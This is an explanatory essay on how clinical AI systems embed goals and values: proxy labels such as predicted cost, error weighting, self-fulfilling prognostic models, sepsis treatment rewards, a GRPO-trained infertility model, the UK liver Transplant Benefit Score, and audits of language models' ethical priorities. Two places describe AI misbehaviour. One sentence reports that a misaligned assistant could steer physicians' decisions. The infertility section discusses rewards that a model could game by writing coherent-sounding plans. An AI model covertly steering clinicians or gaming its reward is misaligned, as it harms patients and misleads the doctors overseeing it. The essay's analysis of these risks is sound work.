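### Opposing evidence, track records and warnings

Another proposal is to show evidence for and against a diagnosis. Xu and colleagues suggest that when a clinician disagrees with the AI, the system could show similar cases or features that conflict with the AI's suggestion. In Zewe's article, the researchers suggest asking for the user's hypothesis and then offering other conditions to consider.

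The sepsis screen already lists the inputs that raised the score and those that lowered it, but these lists explain only the score. A case for and against sepsis would need to mention pancreatitis, which the model was never trained to recognise. A language model could write that case, which might help the doctor think of the alternative. But it might also write an equally fluent argument for an implausible diagnosis and lead her to abandon a correct one. None of the experiments above tested two-sided explanations, so the proposal needs a trial that reports how they change accuracy both when the AI is right and when it is wrong.

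A third remedy is to show doctors how often the AI has been right, which is simpler to use when they cannot judge its explanation. *Can Domain Experts Rely on AI Appropriately?* (2025) tested a basic version with radiologists who diagnosed prostate cancer from MRI scans. They first made their own diagnosis and then saw the AI's. In a later session, they learned how accurate they, the AI and the two together had been, and saw the AI's prediction from the start. The feedback did not significantly improve their accuracy. Radiologists with AI did better than radiologists alone but worse than the AI alone, because they still rejected too much correct advice.

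The AI's overall record may be too general to help with a particular patient. Its record on similar patients would be more useful, but there are seldom enough of them. If the AI was right about 14 of 20 similar patients, its true accuracy for such patients could plausibly be from 48% to 85%. The hospital also has to decide what counts as similar, and it may leave out the feature that causes the errors, such as which scanner was used.

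*Warning people about the risk of AI error* describes experiments in which people classified tissue samples with an AI that made a consistent mistake on one kind of sample, and then classified more samples without it. Earlier research had found that people keep making an AI's mistake after they stop using it. A simple warning about possible errors reduced this effect. But a general warning does not identify which advice is wrong, and a doctor who becomes more suspicious of all of it may also reject more correct advice.

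No single explanation design is likely to suit every clinician. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues studied clinicians who estimated the age of a pregnancy from ultrasound images, and found that some did worse with explanations than without them. Before buying a system, a hospital could test for this by giving its own staff past cases that include known AI errors. It could then compare their accuracy with and without explanations, separately for cases the AI got right and cases it got wrong.

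Such a test would use mistakes that the AI happened to make, which vary in direction from patient to patient. An AI can also bias every decision in the same direction, and researchers reported in October 2026 that a misaligned assistant could steer physicians' decisions.

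## Training goals that differ from the patient's good

An AI can err consistently in one direction because its developers trained it towards something other than the patient's good. Better explanation methods would not correct this. If a model predicts next year's medical bills, a perfectly faithful explanation shows why it predicted those bills, and a doctor who mistakes the score for a measure of illness will misread the explanation too. The training goal can differ from the patient's good because of the label, the weight given to different errors, the treatment that past patients received, or the reward that a treatment system learns to maximize.

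### Predicting cost instead of need

Many US health systems run programmes that give extra care to patients with complex needs. Places are limited, so software ranks the patients. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined one widely used product at an academic hospital. It predicted each patient's future healthcare costs, which its developers used as a stand-in for need. Patients who scored above the 97th percentile automatically became candidates for the programme.

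Black patients had cost less than equally sick white patients, largely because they had less access to care, so the software gave them lower scores. At the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. Black patients made up 17.7% of those above this cutoff. In a simulation, Obermeyer and colleagues replaced healthier white patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients from below it until the two groups were equally sick at the cutoff. This raised the share of Black patients above it to 46.5%.

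Changing the label had a smaller effect than this rise, which *Ethical Issues of Digital Twins for Personalized Health Care Service* attributes to the change. When Obermeyer and colleagues trained new models on the same hospital's data, Black patients made up 14.1% of the top group in a model trained to predict total cost and 26.7% in one trained to predict the number of active chronic conditions.

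The cost model's top group accounted for 16.5% of all costs and 10.5% of all active chronic conditions. For the other model, the figures were 12.1% and 14.8%. Each model was better at predicting its own label, so testing both against the label the developers had chosen would have favoured the model trained on it. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* (2026) similarly argues that a conventional validity check would have approved cost as a reliable, well-measured quantity. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* describes the corrected algorithm as fairer and more accurate, which is true if accuracy means finding sick people. It also notes that the findings come from one algorithm at one centre.

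An explanation of the cost model could easily have hidden the problem. SHAP scores for such a model are amounts of money. Suppose two patients have equally severe heart failure, but one sees a specialist every month and the other can't get appointments. The second patient's explanation might include "few specialist visits: −$5,000". This accurately reflects the model, but a doctor could take it as a sign that the patient's heart failure is stable. Printing "predicted cost next year" above the model's score would probably do more to prevent this mistake than any improvement to the explanation.

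If a model is trained on the wrong label, adding inputs can make it worse. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (2024) revisits the same case to study how the choice of inputs affects which patients a programme finds. For example, living far from a clinic may reduce what a patient spends without making the patient healthier. A model that includes distance would predict costs more accurately but rank patients by need less accurately.

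The number of chronic conditions is also an imperfect measure of need. Well-controlled high blood pressure counts the same as severe kidney disease, and a condition enters the record only after a doctor diagnoses it. Patients with poor access to care may therefore still score too low, though the error appears smaller than with cost, based on the comparison between the two models.

### How much worse a missed case is than a false alarm

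A model can predict the right label and still be trained for the wrong goal, because someone must decide how many false alarms to accept for each additional case found. Suppose a hospital compares two alarm rules on 1,000 patients, 100 of whom have sepsis. Rule A finds 90 of the cases and raises 300 false alarms, while Rule B finds 70 and raises 80.

Rule A classifies 69% of the patients correctly and rule B 89%. Because accuracy weighs both kinds of error equally, it even favours a rule that never raises an alarm, which is right about 90% of the patients. Vickers and Elkin proposed a better comparison in 2006, called net benefit:

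$$\text{net benefit}=\frac{TP}{N}-\frac{1}{w}\cdot\frac{FP}{N}$$

*TP* is the number of cases found, *FP* is the number of false alarms, *N* is the number of patients, and *w* is how many times worse a missed case is than a false alarm.

| Rule | Accuracy | Net benefit if a missed case is 19 times as bad | Net benefit if it is 9 times as bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: 90 cases, 300 false alarms | 69% | 0.074 | 0.057 |
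| B: 70 cases, 80 false alarms | 89% | 0.066 | 0.061 |
| Never raise an alarm | 90% | 0 | 0 |
| Raise an alarm for everyone | 10% | 0.053 | 0 |

A net benefit of 0.074 is equivalent to finding 74 cases per 1,000 patients with no false alarms. Rule A finds 20 more cases than rule B but raises 220 more false alarms, or 11 for each extra case. Rule A is therefore better only if missing a case is more than 11 times as bad as a false alarm.

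The same weight determines the risk at which an alarm is worthwhile. For a patient with risk *p*, an alarm prevents an expected loss of *pw* and causes an expected loss of 1 − *p*, so the hospital should raise one when

$$p>\frac{1}{1+w}$$

The threshold is 5% if *w* is 19 and 10% if *w* is 9. A patient with a 7% risk would trigger an alarm under the first weight but not the second. The model, the patient's risk and the list of influential inputs would be the same in both cases.

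Developers can also build the weight into training by multiplying the loss from each sepsis case by *w*. A model flexible enough to fit the data perfectly then gives a patient with true risk *p* an inflated risk *q*:

$$\ln\frac{q}{1-q}=\ln w+\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

When *w* is 9, a true risk of 10% becomes a predicted risk of 50%. The weight adds the same constant, ln *w*, to every patient's log-odds and to the baseline that SHAP subtracts, so the constant cancels out. If the software calculates SHAP scores on the log-odds scale, as it often does for this kind of model, the scores are the same whichever weight the developers chose. In practice, models fit imperfectly and the scores would differ a little, but a doctor couldn't work out the weight from them.

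A hospital that never discusses how to weigh missed cases against false alarms still uses some weighting. For example, ImmunoScore's low-risk cutoff follows doctors' existing use of early antibiotics, so it inherits whatever balance they had struck between missing sepsis and overusing antibiotics, including any bad habits. If a figure such as "one missed case counts as much as 11 false alarms" were published, nurses, infection specialists and patients could at least dispute it.

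Net benefit counts every case found as a success, even when no treatment helps the patient and finding the case gains nothing. The formula contains no information about treatment.

### Predictions that come true

A risk model learns what happened to past patients under the care they received, which is why the pneumonia model treated asthma as protective. When doctors act on such a model's predictions, they change the outcomes and can make a bad prediction come true.

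*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven et al., 2025) describes a hypothetical hospital that wants to reduce its use of palliative radiotherapy because of the side effects. The hospital decides to keep the treatment for patients with the longest expected survival, and builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour grows. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so they lose the treatment. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiation, so the hospital has withdrawn radiotherapy from the patients it was helping.

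Suppose there are 100 patients of each kind, with these chances of surviving six months:

| Tumour | With radiotherapy | Without radiotherapy |
|---|---|---|
| Slow-growing | 60% | 60% |
| Fast-growing | 40% | 25% |

When the hospital treated everyone, 100 of the 200 patients survived. Under the new policy, 85 survived. The model's AUC rose from 0.60 to 0.68 because the gap in survival between the two groups widened. A hospital that monitored only the AUC would conclude that the model had improved, even though 15 more patients died.

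A feature attribution would show that fast tumour growth lowered the predicted survival. This is faithful to the model, and an oncologist would agree with it. But the decision about radiotherapy depends on a different quantity, the effect of treatment on a patient with features *x*:

$$\tau(x)=P(Y_1=1\mid x)-P(Y_0=1\mid x)$$

*Y₁* is 1 if the patient would survive with treatment, and *Y₀* is 1 if the patient would survive without it. The effect of treatment on survival is 0 for slow-growing tumours and 15 percentage points for fast-growing ones. The model instead ranks patients with slow-growing tumours higher, because it predicts survival under the old policy, in which everyone received radiotherapy.

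Van Amsterdam and colleagues proved that when a treatment never does harm and doctors reserve it for patients with a good predicted outcome, the model's AUC cannot fall. But if everyone received the treatment before, the policy harms any patients who lose it and would have benefited. This can happen however accurate the model was on past data, even if its results at other hospitals were excellent. Doctors do sometimes use predictions this way. Van Amsterdam and colleagues point out that the Manchester score for small-cell lung cancer exists partly to spare patients with a poor outlook from treatment that doctors expect to be futile.

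Conversely, a helpful model can appear to get worse. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that warns of dangerously low blood pressure in patients with sepsis up to six hours ahead. Suppose 60 of 100 high-risk patients and 10 of 100 low-risk patients would develop it without early treatment. Doctors treat the high-risk patients early, and only 20 of them develop it. Forty patients have benefited, but the AUC has fallen from 0.77 to 0.60 and the model now seems to overestimate risk threefold in the high-risk group, so a hospital might switch it off.

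Van Amsterdam and colleagues suggest that this effect might partly explain results such as the first Epic sepsis model's low AUC in Michigan. It seems unlikely to be the main reason, since doctors would have had to prevent a great many cases by acting on the alerts, and Singh's account of the training label explains the result more directly.

Calibration reveals more than the AUC, but hospitals can easily misread it. In the radiotherapy example, the model predicts 40% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, but only 25% now survive, so its predictions for them are too high. Van Amsterdam and colleagues proved that if a model is well calibrated both before and after doctors start using it, either it has not changed anyone's treatment or the changes have had no effect. A model that stays well calibrated has therefore not improved treatment decisions, although most people would find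 its calibration reassuring. It may still be useful for other purposes, such as telling patients what to expect.

These proofs cover a deliberately simple case, in which the model uses one yes-or-no feature and either everyone or no one received the treatment before the model was introduced. Van Amsterdam and colleagues found that the AUC of harmful models sometimes rose by more than 0.1 in simulated data, but they did not measure how often this happens in hospitals. The problem doesn't depend on these simplifications, but a more complicated treatment history would make it harder to tell from the AUC whether a model had done harm.

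Retraining can make a self-fulfilling prediction worse. Balcarcel and colleagues imagine a model that helps decide who receives ECMO, a treatment in which a machine oxygenates the blood outside the body. Doctors withhold ECMO from patients whose predicted chance of survival is below 10%. The model predicts a 9% chance for a patient with severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant, so doctors withhold ECMO and the patient dies. After developers retrain the model on several years of such cases, it predicts no chance of survival for similar patients. ECMO may have improved enough by then to save some of them, but the hospital would have no data to show it.

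*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests giving less statistical weight to outcomes that earlier decisions influenced. This could stop the prediction from falling further, but it would not show what ECMO would have done for the excluded patients. To find that out, researchers need data from similar patients who received it. Models that predict the outcome under each possible treatment address the right question. However, Balcarcel and colleagues warn that these models need either data from large randomised trials or the strong assumption that the records contain everything that influenced both the choice of treatment and the outcome.

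### Rewards for treating sepsis

Some systems recommend treatments instead of predicting risk. They usually learn by reinforcement learning, in which software looks for the sequence of decisions that collects the most reward. The best-known medical example is the AI Clinician (Komorowski et al., 2018), which learned from intensive-care records of patients with sepsis. For every four-hour period, it chose one of 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses. It received a reward only at the end, +100 if the patient was alive 90 days later and −100 if not.

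Survival is much closer to the patient's good than cost is, but this reward still leaves a lot out. The system receives the same +100 whether the patient goes home well or is permanently dependent on dialysis. The reward also does not account for whether the patient would have refused the treatment.

A single reward at the end also makes learning difficult, because it does not show which of many doses mattered. In 2017, Raghu and colleagues added smaller rewards along the way for improvements in lactate and in a score of organ failure. These rewards give the system earlier feedback on whether a dose seemed to help, but the system can then earn reward by lowering a patient's lactate, whether or not this makes the patient safer.

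In 2019 guidelines, Gottesman and colleagues advised readers of such studies to ask whether the system had access to everything that influenced the doctors' decisions. Suppose a doctor sees mottled skin, which is not in the record, and gives a high dose of vasopressor because the patient looks close to death. Many such patients die despite the treatment. The system learns to associate high doses with death and recommends lower ones, even if the high doses saved some of the patients.

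They also advised asking how many past patients had actually received the treatment that the system recommends. If doctors chose the recommended combination 60% of the time, the chance that they did so in all 18 four-hour periods over three days would be 0.6¹⁸, or about one in 10,000. Among 17,000 patients, only about two would have received exactly the recommended treatment. Statistical methods can make some use of partial matches, but an estimate that the policy would save lives may still depend on very few patients. An explanation of how the policy chose a dose would not reveal either problem, because both concern the evidence that the policy works.

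### Rewards for correct answers in infertility care

Developers also use reinforcement learning to train language models, often with a reward that depends only on the final answer. In *The Alignment Paradox of Medical Large Language Models in Infertility Care*, Liu, Long and colleagues (2026) tested whether such a reward makes the rest of the response worse, using 8,201 patient records from a hospital in Chengdu and a medical language model with 8 billion parameters.

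They first trained the model by supervised fine-tuning, which teaches it to imitate example responses containing both reasoning and a treatment plan. Starting from this version, they trained another by group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). In GRPO, the model writes several responses to the same case, software scores each one, and training makes the responses that scored above the group's average more likely. The score was

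$$r=0.2\,r_{\text{type}}+0.3\,r_{\text{strategy}}+0.3\,r_{\text{regimen}}+0.2\,r_{\text{dose}}$$

The four parts are the type of infertility, the treatment strategy (such as standard IVF), the drug regimen for stimulating the ovaries, and the starting dose. The dose earned full marks if it was within 25 units of the dose in the patient's record and half marks if it was within 50. A response with the right type and strategy, the wrong regimen and a dose 40 units off would score 0.2 + 0.3 + 0 + 0.1 = 0.6. The written reasoning earned no marks, so responses with the same plan scored the same regardless of how careful their reasoning was.

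Liu and colleagues tested both versions on 821 other patients. Two specialists in reproductive medicine also rated responses to 100 cases without knowing which version had written each response.

| | Supervised fine-tuning | GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Infertility type correct | 92.6% | 92.6% |
| Treatment strategy correct | 73.8% | 76.5% |
| Drug regimen correct | 63.7% | 62.4% |
| Average of these three | 76.7% | 77.1% |
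| Average dose error (units) | 43.9 | 44.9 |
| Specialists' rating of reasoning (1 to 5) | 4.17 | 4.08 |
| Specialists' rating of feasibility (1 to 5) | 4.21 | 4.09 |
| Responses with unsupported content | 18.5% | 15% |

Liu and colleagues call the pattern an "alignment paradox", in which the version with better automatic scores gets worse ratings from doctors. They describe this finding as exploratory, and the evidence is weak for both the ratings and the scores. The ratings for reasoning and feasibility each differed by about a tenth of a point, and neither difference was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons (*P* = .07 and .06, respectively). The GRPO version's average accuracy was less than half a percentage point higher. Of the four things the reward measured, GRPO improved only the treatment strategy, and that gain was not significant after correction either.

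The two specialists, who also co-wrote the study, gave the same score only 41% of the time, although their scores were within one point of each other in 94% of ratings. The result was clearer when they chose the best response to each case. They preferred the supervised version to the GRPO version in 66% of direct comparisons, but one specialist preferred it 77.5% of the time and the other 54%, so much of the difference may reflect one person's taste.

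The specialists' ratings are not a reliable measure of the patient's good either. They rated the supervised version's plans 4.23 for feasibility when the dose was exactly right and 4.19 when it was wrong. Liu and colleagues take this to mean that the specialists judged the plan as a whole. It could also mean that they rated coherent responses highly whether or not the details were right. Under the automatic scores, a plan is correct if it matches what the hospital's own doctors chose. None of these measures shows whether a patient had a baby or suffered a dangerous reaction to the drugs.

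The study is more useful as a clear example of what a reward leaves out. Liu and colleagues recommend rewarding the reasoning as well. But if the reward came from ratings like these, the model might learn to write plans that sound coherent, which would make its errors harder to notice.

### The Transplant Benefit Score

A goal can also be fully public and still be open to dispute. In 2018, NHS Blood and Transplant, which runs organ donation in the UK, introduced a national scheme for offering livers from deceased donors. Until then, as Allen, Taylor and colleagues describe in *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, livers had gone to transplant centres by region, and each centre had chosen among its patients by estimated need. The new scheme ranks most patients across the country by a Transplant Benefit Score. NHS Blood and Transplant defines this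 as estimated five-year survival after a transplant from the specific donor, minus estimated five-year survival on the waiting list. In terms of expected years of life, the score is

$$\text{TBS}=\int_0^5 S_{\text{transplant}}(t)\,dt-\int_0^5 S_{\text{list}}(t)\,dt$$

*S(t)* is the predicted chance of being alive after *t* years, so each integral is the number of years the patient can expect to live out of the next five. The formula ignores anything that happens after that. Two invented patients show the effect:

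| | Years lived out of the next 5, with and without a transplant | Benefit the score counts | Total years left, with and without a transplant | Total benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 30 | 4.6 and 3.6 | 1.0 | 30 and 6 | 24 |
| Aged 62 | 4.2 and 2.4 | 1.8 | 12 and 3 | 9 |

The older patient gets the liver, although the younger one would gain far more years of life. The older patient is also more likely to die soon without it, which is a good reason to treat them first if the aim is to prevent deaths on the waiting list. The score therefore combines urgency with long-term benefit, and the five-year limit gives urgency much more weight.

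In PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), seven patient organisations argued that the limit underestimates the benefit for younger people. They attributed this to a lack of longer-term data when the scheme began, and asked for more weight on years gained after the fifth. They also quoted a 2024 modelling study by Attia and colleagues, which found that older patients who did not meet the minimum criteria for the waiting list could have a higher predicted benefit than many younger patients with severe disease. According to agediscrimination.info, younger patients were waiting 156 days longer on average than patients over 60.

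NHS Blood and Transplant replied that it has to make difficult choices to save as many lives as possible. Short-term deaths on the waiting list did fall after the scheme began, death rates became similar across age groups, and the patient organisations accept that fewer people now die waiting. The reply is serious because any change that moves younger patients up the list moves others down, and some of those others will die. But it does not justify a limit of exactly five years, and it does not address the patients' other complaint, that the score ignores quality of life. One person who waited over three years described being too ill to work or do anything but nap on the sofa.

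People can inspect the score's rule in advance, which is one condition Babic and colleagues set for rationing. This let outside researchers run the formula on different kinds of patients and show who lost out. A list of influential inputs for one patient would not have revealed the five-year limit, because the limit applies to everyone equally. But publishing the formula was evidently not enough for the people it ranks to understand it, since the patient organisations found the calculation "complex and somewhat abstract" and the weights unclear.

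A review committee has since recommended substantial changes. PSC Support's *NLOS*, a response to a September 2025 draft, supports recommendations to stop using age as an unadjusted variable, to base the score on need, including quality of life, and to let patients appeal. According to the draft, there are few validated tools for measuring quality of life in these patients, so adding it to the score may take longest. Manas (2025), in *Medical Director Bulletin*, announced that the committee had finished and that Ian Rowe, a co-author of the 2024 modelling study, and Lisa Mumford would lead the implementation of its recommendations.

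In July 2026, NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme* still described the scheme as using the Transplant Benefit Score to match livers to patients. According to PSC Support, the draft review stated that adjustments to the scheme agreed more than five years earlier had still not taken effect.

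## The value judgements in language models' clinical advice

The Transplant Benefit Score is a published formula, so patient groups could find its five-year limit and object to it. A general-purpose language model also favours some values over others when it recommends a treatment, but it contains no written formula for how much each one counts. People can only infer its priorities from the advice it gives.

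Many clinical choices depend on priorities as well as facts. Yu, Healey and colleagues (2024), in *Medical Artificial Intelligence and Human Values*, describe a 14-year-old boy at the 10th percentile for height. His growth hormone level counts as normal in many countries but slightly low in the United States. Two years of daily injections carry a small risk of side effects and might add little or nothing to his adult height. The boy may think that even two extra centimetres are worth it, while his doctor or insurer may disagree even if they accept the same probabilities.

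Yu and colleagues had GPT-4 answer this case as the boy's doctor, his insurer and his parents. GPT-4 recommended the hormone when answering as a paediatric endocrinologist, but gave a scientifically grounded argument for refusing it when answering as an insurance representative, according to Harvard Medical School's *AI is Making Medical Decisions* (2025).

Medical ethics often sorts competing considerations into four principles. Autonomy means respecting the patient's wishes, beneficence means acting in the patient's best interest, nonmaleficence means avoiding foreseeable harm, and justice means fairly balancing the good of individuals and the public. Suppose a man with advanced cancer wants another round of chemotherapy that will probably make him sicker without prolonging his life. Autonomy favours giving him the chemotherapy, but nonmaleficence counts against it. The principles are deliberately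 unranked, so two conscientious doctors can apply them and reach opposite conclusions.

### How a model acquires priorities that nobody chose

Yu and colleagues point out that values enter a language model at every stage of its development. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of text containing many attitudes to illness and treatment. In fine-tuning, contractors write example answers and rank alternative ones. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict these rankings and supplies the reward for further training. OpenAI used only about 40 contractors for InstructGPT, a predecessor of GPT-4. A contractor who compares two answers about a feeding tube may never think about autonomy or beneficence, but the ranking still favours one of these values over the other.

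Training can also turn a slight preference among contractors into a nearly fixed rule. Suppose 60% of them prefer an answer that urges a reluctant patient to accept treatment, and 40% prefer one that supports the refusal. A reward model typically represents this as a difference in reward, Δ*r*, of ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.4. If further training fully optimises the reward, the odds of urging treatment become

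$$\text{new odds}=\text{old odds}\times e^{\Delta r/\beta}$$

where β sets how strongly training keeps the model close to its earlier behaviour. If the model was equally likely to give either answer before and β is 0.1, it will now urge treatment 98% of the time. Nobody decided that treatment should override this patient's wishes, and the contractors were almost evenly divided.

### The Human Values Project

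In *Systematic Characterization of the Effectiveness of Alignment in Large Language Models* (2024), Isaac Kohane, a co-author of the growth hormone paper, tested how closely models' priorities matched his own. He took 200 pairs of fictional patients and chose which patient in each pair a doctor should see first. Three models then chose from the same pairs. He measured agreement with kappa, which is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.17 for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0.23 for Gemini Advanced. On the pairs marked as hard, it was between 0.01 and 0.11.

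Kohane then gave the models 100 of his other decisions as examples. GPT-4o's agreement with him rose to 0.26, but Gemini's fell to 0.14 and Claude's to 0.05. Newer models may learn better from examples. The low agreement does not show that these models chose badly, because another doctor might also have disagreed with Kohane. He stresses that such choices have no single gold standard.

A better reference would record the decisions of many different people. *The Human Values Project* (Kohane, 2025) proposes an international effort to collect such decisions from professionals and lay people across a wide range of clinical situations. According to Mount Sinai's account of a lecture Kohane gave in December 2025, the project aims to measure both how models respond to ethical dilemmas by default and how far people can change those responses.

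### Inferring priorities from decisions

The most detailed audit so far, *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (Chandak, Alkin and colleagues, 2026), uses 50 dilemmas from fields such as palliative care, psychiatry and organ transplantation. A language model drafted 110 candidate cases, and two physicians reviewed each one and rejected 60. Each case offers two medically reasonable recommendations, with hidden tags that record whether each recommendation promotes, violates or does not affect each of the four principles. In one case, holding a psychiatric patient involuntarily promotes beneficence and nonmaleficence but violates autonomy and justice.

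Twelve models answered every case ten times, and 25 US physicians answered each case once. In the typical case, the physicians split 18 to 7. The typical model gave the same answer at least nine times out of ten in 82% of cases, and it was no less consistent on the cases that divided the physicians most. When Chandak and colleagues removed the instruction to choose between the two options, about 99% of responses still recommended one of them.

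A single decision seldom reveals which principle mattered. A doctor who chooses the involuntary hold may care most about beneficence or most about nonmaleficence, since the hold promotes both. Chandak and colleagues therefore look for the weights that best explain all 50 decisions together:

$$\ln\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}=\sum_v w_v\,\Delta_{i,v},\qquad \pi_v=\frac{e^{w_v/T}}{\sum_u e^{w_u/T}}$$

Here *pᵢ* is the share of answers that choose the first option in case *i*. The tags count as +1 for "promotes", 0 for "neutral" and −1 for "violates", and Δ is the first option's tag minus the second's. If the first option promotes autonomy and violates beneficence and the second does the reverse, Δ is 2 for autonomy and −2 for beneficence. The fitted weights *w* measure how strongly each principle influences the decision. The second formula converts these weights into shares *π* that add up to 100%. *T*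 is fixed at 0.262 because that value best recovered the known priorities of simulated decision makers.

Eight of the 12 models had priorities within the range of the individual physicians. The other four, GPT-5.2, Grok 4, Kimi K2 and Perplexity's Sonar Pro, were further from the physicians' pooled priorities than 95% of physicians were. They gave autonomy a share of 6% to 13%, compared with 43.7% in the physicians' pooled priorities.

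These shares exaggerate the difference in behaviour. If the other three principles divide the remainder equally, and a case sets autonomy directly against one of them, the formula gives the pooled physicians a 61% chance of choosing the option that favours autonomy and the four outlying models a 30% to 39% chance. This difference is still large for a patient who wants to refuse treatment, but much smaller than the shares of 43.7% and 6% suggest.

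The tags are also open to dispute. When other physicians retagged the cases, any two of them agreed on only 59% of the labels. They disagreed mostly about whether a principle was at stake at all. With the new tags, the models closest to the physicians and those furthest from them were generally the same as before, but only six of the 12 models kept the same top principle. The comparison with physicians is therefore more reliable than a claim that a particular model puts justice first.

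The models differed from each other about as much as the physicians did, but a patient who uses a hospital's chatbot gets advice from only one model. If 1,000 patients with the typical dilemma each saw a random member of the panel, about 280 would get the minority's advice. A consistent model would give all 1,000 the same advice. Consistency has some merit, because advice that depends on who is on duty doesn't reflect the patient's values either. But patients can get a second opinion from another doctor, while asking the same model again will probably produce the same answer.

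### Agreement that hides a trade-off

Models may also weigh risks differently in routine care, where choices pose no obvious ethical dilemma. *What do LLMs value?* (Chandak, Healey and colleagues, 2026) asked five commercial models to judge which synthetic glucose records of people with type 1 diabetes showed better control. It compared their answers with the Glycemia Risk Index, a score that reflects how clinicians rank such records. Newer models matched the index better than older ones, but some still weighed mildly low and mildly high glucose differently.

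Suppose Ana's glucose is mildly low 2% of the time and mildly high 22% of the time, while Ben's is mildly low 6% of the time and mildly high 14% of the time. Ben spends more time in the normal range, 80% compared with 76%. His glucose is better controlled if low and high glucose are equally bad, but Ana's is better controlled if low glucose is more than twice as bad as high glucose. Most pairs of patients are not this close, so two models can rank nearly everyone the same way and still disagree about patients like Ana and Ben.

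The index reflects professional opinion, so agreeing with it does not guarantee better health. According to *The Evolving Landscape of Continuous Glucose Monitoring Metrics in Type 1 Diabetes*, it is based on 330 clinicians' rankings of the records of 225 adults, and researchers still need to establish how well it predicts long-term complications.

### Ethics recommendations across models

*Variation in Medical Ethics Recommendations Across Large Language Models* (Mitsuyama, Watanabe and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 60 short cases, each ending in a yes-or-no question about a proposed action. Four of the models answered yes 39% to 44% of the time, while Llama-3-8B, a small older model, did so 17% of the time. Models with similar totals still differed on individual cases. On average, any two of the five models gave the same answer 79% of the time, so replacing one with another would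 change about one recommendation in five. The researchers set no correct answers and do not claim to measure which model is more ethical.

Zhao, Han and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models on 208 rare-disease cases in *Rare Diseases, Common Dilemmas* and found that all of them put justice first. The models usually treated justice as equal shares, even when one patient's need was greater. This uniformity seems to conflict with the variety in the 50-dilemma audit, but the mix of cases may explain much of the difference. About 60% of the cases that specified a decision-maker named a committee. The models favoured justice when a committee was deciding, but moved towards beneficence when a clinician was deciding and towards autonomy when the patient was. The same models might have shown different priorities on a benchmark with fewer committee cases.

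### Allocation between equally needy patients

*Social Status and Clinical Resource Allocation by a Large Language Model* (Gandhi and Balas, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that a model used considerations it should have ignored. Gandhi and Balas had one version of GPT-5 make 30,618 choices between two patients across seven scenarios involving scarce services, such as an early specialist appointment or a place with a complex care team. The instructions stated that both patients had the same clinical need, prognosis and expected benefit. Only social and demographic details varied.

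| Patient's attribute | Compared with | Change in chance of selection (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Indigenous | White | +30.7 |
| Black | White | +16.3 |
| Asian | White | +12.8 |
| Large public following | No public visibility | −16.1 |
| Major donor | Non-donor | −18.0 |
| Friend of the institution's leaders | No connection | −19.4 |
| High-status job | Hourly or service work | −19.5 |

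Each change is measured from a 50% chance of being chosen, averaged over both orders in which the two patients could be listed. The model chose the patient listed first 76.6% of the time, a preference that no ethical theory could justify.

The other preferences are more debatable. Gandhi and Balas apply the standard that changing an irrelevant detail should not change the decision. One could argue that donors and leaders' friends often get favours in real hospitals, and that a preference for disadvantaged groups corrects for this. But a hospital that wanted such a policy would have to adopt it openly and defend it, whereas the model applied one without being asked.

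A forced choice between patients with equal need shows how a model breaks ties, but not how much greater a white patient's need would have to be to outweigh its preference for Indigenous patients. The model also gave each patient a priority score from 0 to 100. It could have scored them equally, but it scored Indigenous patients about 17 points higher than otherwise similar white patients. This gap suggests that the preference is more than a tie-break, although the model gave the scores together with its choice and may have adjusted them to fit it. Since the patients had equal need, a lottery would have been a fair way to decide.

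### What a rationale leaves out

A model's explanation can mention every relevant principle without showing which one determined its recommendation. Chandak and colleagues scored how fully the models' explanations covered the principles on both sides. In the psychiatric case, an explanation that mentioned beneficence, nonmaleficence and autonomy but not justice would score 0.75, the average of full coverage on one side and half on the other. The models averaged 0.86, so a doctor would usually read a balanced discussion. But two models could write the same discussion while giving autonomy very different weights and recommending opposite treatments.

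This would be a problem even if every sentence of the rationale were faithful, because "I considered the patient's wishes" is compatible with giving those wishes almost any weight. Models' general statements about their priorities may not help either. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) cites earlier work that found substantial differences between the preferences models state and those their choices imply.

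The rationale also does not show whether the advice would have been different for a patient with other values. Basu (2026), in *The Value Sensitivity Gap*, tested this by adding statements such as "Quality of life matters more than length of life" to a cancer case and a heart case. Four models rated how aggressive their recommended treatment was, from 1 to 5. Every response acknowledged the patient's values, but the ratings moved by an average of only 0.5 to 1.1 points. Basu describes this as 3% to 7% of the largest possible change, but the largest possible change on this scale is 4 points, so it is 13% to 27%.

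A small change in the advice may sometimes be right. The heart patient, for example, had chest discomfort, and a doctor might recommend the same urgent tests whatever the patient thought about longevity. The direction of the change is more informative than its size. When the patient's statement implied a direction, DeepSeek-R1's ratings always moved that way, while Gemini 3 Pro's did so in 62.5% of trials. This was a pilot with two cases and one run of each trial, and the models rated their own advice, so it cannot rank them reliably. It does show why a model's acknowledgement of a patient's values is weak evidence that they affected its recommendation.

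A doctor can check whether a model's advice takes account of a patient's preference by asking again with the preference reversed. If the advice stays the same, either the medical facts justify it whichever the patient prefers or the model gives the preference too little weight, and the doctor can then consider which. Having the model list the patient's values first is no substitute for this check. When Basu required GPT-5.2 to do so before it reasoned about the case, its advice became slightly less responsive to those values.

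### What forced choices can show

In a real consultation, a doctor facing one of these dilemmas would often look for a compromise. She might ask why the patient refuses, call the family, or suggest trying the treatment for three days. Chandak and colleagues designed their cases to rule out such compromises, because otherwise the answers would be hard to compare. The cases therefore don't show whether a model that overrides a patient's autonomy when it has only two options would ask the questions that could reveal a third.

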